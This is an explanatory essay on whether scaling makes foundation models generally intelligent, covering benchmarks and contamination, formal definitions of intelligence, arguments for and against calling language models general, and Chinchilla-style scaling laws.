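# Does scale make foundation models general, and how do benchmarks shape what they learn?

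## Narrow systems, foundation models and benchmarks: what the dispute is about

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks, with or without further training. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Before about 2018, most AI systems were narrow systems, each built for a single task such as playing Go or labelling photographs.

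Researchers agree that foundation models do more things than narrow systems did, but disagree about why. Some think a new kind of generality appears once a model and its training data become large enough. Others think foundation models are the same kind of system as before, only much larger, and do many things because their training data contained many things. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Developers also use benchmarks to decide how to train the next model, so benchmarks influence the models they measure.

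### Three narrow systems

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It examined between 100 and 200 million moves a second on 480 custom chess chips, and its engineers had built knowledge about good and bad positions into the hardware. None of this was useful outside chess. In an interview for AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), Deep Blue's co-creator Murray Campbell said that changing the rules "even a little bit" would have meant starting the design again.

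AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Much of its skill came from training rather than from rules written by programmers. It relied on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the parameters) so that the network makes fewer mistakes. AlphaGo could not play chess or even noughts and crosses. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with one general training method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network was still narrow.

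An image classifier gives a photograph one label from a fixed list. The standard test in the 2010s was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best classifiers could tell closely related breeds of spaniel apart, but they could not count the dogs in a picture, describe what the dogs were doing, or name an animal that was missing from the list. Engineers could, however, train a finished classifier a little further on a smaller set of other pictures, and this often worked better than training a new one from scratch. Doing better on one kind of task because of training on another is called transfer, and foundation models grew out of it.

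### How developers make a foundation model

People had to label the ImageNet photographs by hand, and the amount of work limited how far anyone could take the method. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage in making a foundation model, avoids this work by making exercises from the data itself. The developer hides part of a text, has the model predict it, and adjusts the parameters according to the error. Because the hidden text is the answer, every web page can supply exercises. BERT, a language model that Google developed in 2018, learned by filling gaps in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts". OpenAI's GPT models, and most chatbots since, learn by predicting the next piece of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

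This stage produces a model that continues text, which is not quite what most users want. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people prefer, or reward it for verifiable solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The user then describes a task in a prompt, in ordinary language and perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model attempts it without any change to its parameters.

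Scale means the amount of computation, data and parameters that goes into a model. It once referred mainly to pre-training, but developers now also devote a lot of computation to post-training and to thinking time, when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of the improvements since January 2025 to post-training and thinking time rather than to larger models alone. So "scale" may refer to rather different things in claims about 2021 and claims about 2026.

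### The Stanford report and its critics

The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). They conceded that the technology was "not new", since neural networks and the practice of generating training tasks from unlabelled data had both existed for decades. They argued that transfer learning made foundation models possible and that scale made them powerful.

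Bommasani and colleagues mainly claimed that foundation models extended a trend towards emergence, meaning behaviour that arises in training without anyone constructing it. With the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers stopped specifying how to do a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples. With deep learning, around 2010, they also stopped specifying which features of an image or a sentence mattered. With foundation models, whole functions emerged. The prime example was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could take up a task from a prompt alone, an ability called in-context learning, which nobody had specifically trained it for or expected. Bommasani and colleagues also pointed to homogenization, in which developers were building more and more applications on the same few models, so any flaw in one model would reach everything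 built on it.

The name "foundation model" is modest in that it implies the model is unfinished and needs adaptation before it is useful. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hid this.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of relying on neural networks alone, objected the same year in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that "foundation models" was a new name for an existing general approach, in which a big network is trained on an enormous amount of data and then adapted to more specific tasks. They called the results closer to "parlor tricks" than to genuine intelligence. BERT completed "A robin is not a __" with "bird", exactly as it did without the "not". Given a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 had the person drink it and die.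 They added that AI's conspicuous successes, such as AlphaGo, the quiz-playing system Watson and the poker program Libratus, had come from specialised designs, and they saw no reason to think that foundation models could replicate such feats on their own.

The two camps disagreed less about novelty than their tone suggests. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) answered their critics by repeating that the models rest on "standard ideas in transfer learning", applied at very large scale. They also denied claiming that these models alone were the foundation of AI. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2021) criticized the Stanford group from the opposite direction. He thought they were right about emergence but too timid in following it to its conclusions.

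The two sides still disagreed about whether an old method, made large enough, yields something different in kind. Marcus and Davis's examples could not settle this, because they showed that the models of 2020 and 2021 were unreliable, which the Stanford group had not denied. Some of the gaps they listed have since closed. For instance, they doubted that a foundation model could convert rupees into Danish kroner, because it was bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. Developers now routinely connect models to web search and other tools. But Marcus and Davis had specified "on their own", so it is fair to ask whether using such tools counts as an ability of the model or of the system around it.

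### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark has four parts, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, illustrate with MNIST, a well-known test from 1998:

- The learning problem fixes what the model has to predict. For MNIST this is which digit, from zero to nine, appears in a small grey image of handwriting.
- The data come in two portions, one for training and one for evaluation.
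- The metric turns answers into a number, here the share of digits the model identifies correctly.
- A public leaderboard ranks the models by that number.

Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to 100% that it no longer distinguishes between them.

A score is an average over the evaluation items. If *f* is the model, each *x* an input, each *y* its correct answer, *n* the number of items and *ℓ* the penalty for a wrong answer, then the measured error is

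(1/*n*) × Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*).

Researchers want to know the error a model would make on fresh items of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for inferring this error from a benchmark score: the evaluation items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently from one fixed population; and there must be enough of them. Even when all three hold, the score describes performance only on this learning problem. A wider claim, such as "the model can read handwriting", needs construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is said to measure.

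This way of working came out of a funding problem. Early AI researchers promised a great deal; in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. In the same decade J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs judged that machine translation researchers were falling for attractive theories instead of showing results, and American funding for the field collapsed. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, needed a way to tell whether the work it funded was making progress, and in the late 1980s it adopted what people now call the common task framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the idea to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA.

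Under the framework, every team worked on the same task with the same public training data. A referee withheld the test data and computed the scores. For translation, IBM could use the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Teams with incompatible theories could compete on a single score, which also gave funders a way to judge their work. The framework spread from translation and speech recognition to most of machine learning. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (2025) lists ImageNet, matches in Go and shogi, and Atari video games among the common tasks that produced landmark systems.

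Those were mostly contests between narrow systems, and the framework suited them well because everyone knew what the task was and what the entrants had trained on. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that foundation models changed both conditions. Models now train on large parts of the web, so the person running the test neither knows nor controls what a model has already seen. And because one model can attempt almost any task, researchers combine scores from many tests into a single ranking. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmark scores into one number per model.

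Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it violates the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions. Training on the test task means training on data that resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing its test items. This is harder to deal with because all three conditions can still hold. The score can then be accurate for that learning problem, yet it may be little evidence of how the model would do on anything else.

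### Three things that "general" can mean

A system can be called general because it does many tasks, because training on some tasks helps it with others it has not trained for, or because it learns new tasks with little practice. Formal definitions of intelligence give these abilities different weight, and much of the argument about foundation models comes from people switching between these meanings.

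*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network of about 1.2 billion parameters trained to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. For control tasks, such as games and simulated robots, Gato learned largely from recordings of specialist programs, each already good at its own task. Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's level. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. On 23 Atari games it matched or beat the average human score, though the specialists that had supplied the recordings were still better.

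That is a very general program by the first meaning. But all of those tasks were in its training data, so the result could be due to coverage, where a system does well on a task because similar tasks were in the data. A box containing all the specialist programs, with a switch that recognised the task and turned on the right one, would match the specialists on every task, which Gato did not. Yet the box would involve no transfer between tasks and could not learn a new game.

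To find out whether Gato was more than a collection of separate skills in one network, one would have to leave a task out of training and see whether training on the others helped with it. Reed and colleagues hypothesized separately that such an agent could adapt to new tasks with little extra data, and they tested this through further training.

Speed of learning has to be measured separately, by counting the examples or attempts a system needs to reach a given level. Training on one game might help a program with another, but the program might still need millions of rounds of practice. In-context learning looks like fast learning because a few examples in a prompt are enough, but those examples may either teach the model something new or only indicate which of the many tasks in its training data the user has in mind.

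Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", makes a similar distinction. Marcus, in *AGI versus "broad, shallow intelligence"*, quotes him as saying that the term always meant a human-like ability to generalise from experience to very different situations, as well as a human range of knowledge and capability.

### The two positions

Those who see a new kind of generality argue that a model trained at sufficient scale cannot predict text of every sort by storing each case separately. It has to acquire knowledge and procedures that serve many purposes, which it can then use on tasks nobody planned for. In-context learning in GPT-3 was an early sign of this. On this view, breadth is a by-product of transfer, and larger models should improve on tasks of every kind, including those far from their training data. Scores on unrelated tests should be correlated,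 with a general factor, a single statistical dimension, accounting for much of the variation between models. Specialised designs should also become less competitive. Reed and colleagues observed that generic models that make better use of computation have historically tended to overtake specialised ones in the end.

Those who see foundation models as very large narrow systems argue that they look general mainly because their training data covers so much. A model trained on much of what people have written will seldom meet a question unlike anything in its data, so it can look general while generalising no further than an ImageNet classifier did. Marcus calls the result "broad, shallow intelligence". If this view is right, performance should be jagged, with a model excelling at some tasks and failing at others that a person would consider similar. The International AI Safety Report describes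 systems that answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in an image. Scores should also drop when someone alters a familiar test, and gains should cluster where developers have collected data or built exercises, often in areas that benchmarks cover.

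## Arguments for and against calling large models general

The two positions rest on different ideas of machine intelligence. Much of their vocabulary comes from two formal definitions, one based on how well a system succeeds across many situations and the other on how efficiently it learns.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the first in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent takes actions, and its environment answers with observations and with a number, the reward, which shows how well things are going. A game of chess is an environment in this sense, and so is guessing the result of a coin toss. The formal version is

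Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

- Υ(*π*) is the universal intelligence of the agent *π*.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it.
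- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.

Deep Blue scores very low by this formula. It collects a high reward in chess, but the formula gives chess little weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue fails in almost every other environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. The measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from experience, though it ignores how much computation they use. No program can compute *K* exactly, so nobody can calculate a language model's exact score, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

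In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a known task is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much it practised and how far the test differed from the practice. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practise equally on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

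Chollet expressed the gap between practice and test as a fraction. Let *T* be the shortest program that does best on the training situations, and *S* the shortest program that does well enough on the test. Then

generalisation difficulty = *H*(*S* | *T*) / *H*(*S*),

where *H*(*S*) is the length of *S*, and *H*(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest program that turns *T* into *S*. The value is 0 if the training solution already works on the test, and close to 1 if it hardly helps.

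In this scheme, a classifier that recognises cats in new photographs shows only local generalisation. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would show broad generalisation, and a system that handled entirely new kinds of task would show extreme generalisation. The tasks have to be new to the developers as well as to the system, because otherwise the developers may have worked out the solutions themselves. Chollet therefore argued that adding tasks to a benchmark does not turn a test of skill into a test of generality if everyone knows the tasks beforehand.

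The definitions also differ in scope. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, whereas Chollet thinks intelligence can be measured meaningfully only against the range of human tasks. He did not present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it describes efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence.

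### The argument from text prediction

A simple argument against calling large models general is based on their pre-training. AlphaGo is generally considered narrow because it did only one task, playing Go. A language model also does only one task, predicting text, so by this reasoning it is narrow too, however large it becomes.

A single prediction task can draw on narrow or broad knowledge. Predicting the next move in Go requires knowledge of Go. Predicting what follows "17 × 24 =" is easier for a system that can multiply, and predicting the end of a court judgment is easier for one that knows some law. Legg and Hutter discussed this point long before ChatGPT, in connection with a proposal to replace the Turing test with a test of text compression. In the Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Compressing text well is mathematically equivalent to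 predicting it well. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people, who can use general knowledge and follow the logic of an argument, needed about 1 bit. A program that predicted dialogue extremely well would know which replies were plausible, and could therefore pass the Turing test.

This reply shows that one training task can call for many abilities, but not that any model has acquired them. A model can reduce its errors by memorising common phrases as well as by learning to multiply. Legg and Hutter themselves mentioned the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. The premise is also dated, since post-training now rewards models for solving problems and completing tasks.

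### Breadth that developers build domain by domain

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, makes a better argument in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, concluding that the models are much less general than people. He accepts that they are more general than systems built to play Go or predict house prices, and attributes this to the range of topics on the public web. Progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of that text. To improve a model's work in a particular programming language or a niche of finance, researchers now have to find or generate data for that domain, then clean and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. People generalise to a wider range of tasks from far less text and practice.

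Others have described the same pattern. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) pointed to a supply chain of companies that build environments where AI models practice tasks such as writing financial models in Excel. He argued that if AI models will soon learn on the job, building these environments is pointless, and if they won't, human-like AI is not imminent. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argued that the industry had narrowed its aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research.

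All this is good evidence of how developers work, but weaker evidence of what models can do. A company may build an Excel environment because the model cannot learn Excel otherwise, or because practice is the quickest way to make a product customers will buy. Human doctors also train for years in one domain, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. So Ng's comparison depends on how much practice models and humans need, which is Chollet's criterion, and on how much practice in one domain helps in others. Ng accepts that models generalise to a limited degree, and he expects this and the piecemeal work to keep progress rapid.

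*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* offers a compromise. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. Training a large language model (LLM) may build a great deal of the first and much less of the second, though there is no sharp boundary between them. The author once thought that human-level performance on the SAT, the American college admission test, would mean artificial general intelligence. Models then did very well on the SAT but remained mediocre at many other things.

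### Frozen skills

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argued that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, that current systems learn very slowly, and that scale cannot compensate. The main example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After learning from recordings of human games, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Bouchard allowed a human professional a generous 23 years of practice and still found that people learn more than 2,500 times faster. AlphaStar's skill stayed fixed after training, while its human opponents could keep learning how to beat it.

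Bouchard gave five reasons why more scale would not close the gap:

1. Electricity and hardware are limited. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) for language models by as much again would take five times the world's annual electricity production and a million data centres.
2. Models cannot learn from video in the way they learn from text.
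3. Most human skills have no large dataset. Recordings of psychotherapy, for instance, are scarce because the sessions are private.
4. Many skills require people to adapt to changes as they happen, with very little data.
5. Language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field.

In 2026, AI systems solved a series of open mathematical problems, which removed the fifth premise. This also weakens others on the list, because Bouchard had used the absence of new ideas as evidence that models can do hardly anything beyond their training data, and had argued that systems with such poor data efficiency could not do research. In a follow-up, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard wrote that language models had made no progress at all on generalisation, a claim that is now very hard to defend.

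The other premises hold up to varying degrees. The core of the argument is that people can learn many things from far less data than models need, and both sides accept this. The figure of 2,500 is poor evidence for it. AlphaStar was a narrow system, so we cannot infer from its training time how many examples a foundation model needs for a new task. The comparison also does not control for priors, as Chollet's definition requires, since a human player starts with evolved abilities. Data on private or unusual skills is still scarce, although practice environments can make up for some of the shortage. The claim about video described the research of late 2025, and a single advance could overturn it. On electricity, David Mathers replied in the comments that better algorithms had also driven progress, and that nobody knows how much computation AGI would need.

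In the same exchange, Bouchard called language models "just another narrow AI", comparable to AlphaGo. Mathers answered that the learning techniques, at least, seemed more general than the systems, because they had worked on images, language, code, Go and proteins. That is true, but a general method can still produce only narrow systems. AlphaZero, for example, used one method to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

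### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the 2023 Noema article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models were general. They compared these models to ENIAC, which was completed in 1945 and was the first general-purpose electronic computer, though slow and unreliable by later standards. By this analogy, a system can be general and still be bad at many things.

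A fuller argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a group from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, which means competence in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth).
2. We recognise it in other people from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
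3. Current language models supply the same kinds of evidence, often more than we ask of people.
4. We should not demand more of machines than of people.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence, each harder to reach than the last. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than actual humans. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. Chen and colleagues think that models have reached both of these tiers. To call a model general, they do not require the highest tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because it is beyond nearly all people. They also do not require perfection,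 mastery of every subject or a human-like design.

Philosophers disputed many of the essay's answers to objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

| Objection to calling models general | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Reply on Daily Nous |
|---|---|---|
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too | Elisa Freschi: the models' mistakes can be of a completely different type |
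| They have no body | We would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence | Will Conner: the real concern is adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, which Hawking could do |
| They form no goals of their own | An oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent | Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
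| They need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year | Freschi: the gap suggests that a baby recognises patterns while a model relies on sheer quantity |

The chess example works only if intelligence means skill. For Chollet, the player who needed one year has shown more intelligence, other things being equal. Daniel Story noticed a related shift in the essay, which begins with a definition based on human abilities (being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do) but then dismisses the requirement of a body as biased towards humans.

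Marcus accepts much of the claim that large models are broad, but he calls what they have "broad, shallow intelligence". He thinks they use the right kind of language for almost any problem without reliably understanding it. Given a river-crossing puzzle, for example, they may answer by analogy with similar puzzles on the internet instead of reasoning about boats, people and rivers. His 2022 definition of AGI requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to" a human's, so a model could meet the ENIAC standard without meeting his.

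### Whether behaviour is enough

Philosophers call reasoning from behaviour to its most likely cause "inference to the best explanation". Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that such an inference must use all the available information, including how the behaviour came about. In principle, an enormous look-up table could store a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, which supports the inference.

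The look-up table shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues can accept this, since they treat no single test as definitive. Maudlin also said that language models prove an unintelligent system of practical size can give generally good answers, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The demand to consider how answers arise is more useful. We know roughly how much a student can have read before an exam, but for a model trained on much of the web, memory of similar questions is a serious alternative explanation of a high score, and the score alone cannot rule it out.

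Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, made two objections to the *Nature* essay. One is that benchmarks isolate particular skills and are easy to game, so success on them need not carry over to new situations. The other is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen, yet few would credit them with flexible reasoning. In a more recent comparison, language models and people often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources but applied different criteria. Where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

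The news experiment is useful because it found a difference in behaviour that the final verdicts did not show. But a different process is not necessarily a narrow one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original meaning of AGI. The definition supports their demand for success in unfamiliar environments, but it does not support a requirement about mechanism, because it counts only rewards and places no limits on an agent's internal workings.

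They gave little weight to language models' proofs of some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They noted that some of these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, and that the proofs mainly recombined known techniques. But obscurity cannot explain the AI proofs of famous problems that came later in 2026. They also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of output for given inputs, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on costs and the pace of adoption as well as on AI's ability.

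Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, whatever the evidence. They say machine learning gives guarantees only if the situations a system meets in use follow the same statistical pattern as its training data. In their view, human minds and societies are complex systems whose patterns keep changing, so nobody can collect an adequate sample or build an adequate model of them, and computers can only run models. They are right about the guarantee, but a system can succeed without one, and people also have to learn from a past that differs from the future. They also accept that partial models of complex systems are possible, and give language models as an example, so how much a partial model can do remains open.

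### Whether to keep the word "intelligence"

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with a computer and seems good only because other people are worse. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

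Chollet had reached a similar view. People navigate well in two dimensions and are nearly helpless in four. If every system has such limits, calling one "general" or "narrow" means little until someone specifies a range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop generality as a goal and aim instead for systems that adapt quickly and can learn a wide range of tasks. They point out that researchers can measure speed of adaptation, whereas a definition based on doing tasks requires an ever-growing list of tests.

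Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would keep "generality" and drop "intelligence". Evaluators, they say, often assume that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability (stability) and that a hidden property called intelligence explains success (realism). Neither is necessary. They define the generality of a model *M* as

*E*(*M*) = the average of *f*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*,

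where *f*(*t*) is the model's performance on a task, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is the distribution of tasks that matter. They add that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test intelligence, are not always the ones that users prefer.

The proposal avoids a long debate about minds, but someone still has to choose *Q* and so decide which tasks count. The average also doesn't reflect how the model achieved its performance. A collection of specialist programs with a switch to select among them would score very well, so the definition doesn't distinguish covering many tasks from transferring what was learned on one task to another.

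Dhar and colleagues propose another measure, in which they plot success against difficulty and take a narrow spread as a sign of generality. If a model solves every task up to difficulty *a* and none beyond, the square of its spread is *a*³/12, so a stronger model counts as less general than a weaker one. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate measure of ability.

### Which disagreements are about facts

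Some people on the two sides would still disagree even if they knew the result of every possible experiment, because they define general intelligence differently. Chen and colleagues agree with Bouchard that models learn less efficiently than people, but only Bouchard thinks this disqualifies them. Whether general intelligence requires a body, independent goals, human-like reliability or a particular kind of mechanism also depends on the definition. The philosophy blog *Turing cycles* concludes that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so models have it in one sense and lack it in another.

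Experiments would resolve other disagreements, because the two positions predict different results. They can show how much a model's work in medicine improves after practice with spreadsheets, how many examples it needs to learn a task missing from its training data, and whether its score drops when someone rewrites the questions.

Chollet has also suggested a practical test, which Marcus quotes. Under this test, AGI will have arrived when it is no longer easy to invent problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI models cannot. Legg agreed, provided that the problems are cognitive. In 2025, Chollet and Legg both thought that AI had not yet passed. Someone who rejects both their formal definitions can still use this test, but it cannot detect weaknesses that models and people share.

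## What scaling curves show: smooth loss, uneven tasks and apparent jumps

If scale brings a new kind of generality, larger models should improve on tasks of every kind. Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas they fit to many small training runs to predict how a larger model will perform. Scaling laws predict a model's average error on text quite well, but they are much less accurate at predicting its performance on particular tasks.

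### A formula for average loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigned probability *p* to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*). The loss is 0 when *p* is 100% and about 2.3 when *p* is 10%. Pre-training lowers the average loss over a huge amount of text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

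*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write.
- *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

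The constants in the original publication were substantially off because of rounding and a fitting program that stopped too early. They implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants imply about 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the coloured dots in a figure and refitted the formula. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 (the original had 410.7) and *β* = 0.3658.

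We can use these constants to compare Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models that took about the same amount of computation to train. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (*E*) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
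| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted total | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

So the formula correctly predicts that Chinchilla is the better model. The predicted difference is small, with the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rising from 13.5% to 13.9%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

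The formula also implies diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the part of the loss caused by limited model size, and halving that part takes about seven times as many parameters.

According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original training runs well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger amounts of computation. The best-known rule derived from it, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately exceed this ratio because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run.

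### Why average loss does not say which tasks improve

Suppose one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5 because it has learned to add. Its average loss falls by only 0.0025, a tenth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Predicting common phrases slightly better could lower the average by the same amount, so the average loss doesn't show whether the model learned arithmetic.

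Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was uneven. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, matched Gopher in two, and did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. One pair of models is weak evidence of any pattern, but Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found similar unevenness in a larger collection of results. Of the 46 tasks they re-examined from an earlier study, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

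Some of this irregularity comes from the way researchers run the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one study found that performance rose and fell, while another found a clean upward trend. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another case, a trend was hidden only because the models had losses that were too similar. The text used to measure loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web pages, the training dataset that had seemed worse for one task seemed better.

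Loss still helps predict task performance. Several studies that Lourie and colleagues cite found that models of different sizes tend to do equally well on tasks if they have the same loss. So scale improves performance broadly on average, as those who see a new kind of generality in foundation models expect. But it does not improve performance on every task, and a smooth loss curve is not evidence that it does.

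### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Tasks where performance stays low and then rises sharply have drawn the most attention. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition is narrower than the Stanford report's, which meant behaviour nobody had deliberately built in. An ability could be emergent in the Stanford sense and still improve gradually with model size.

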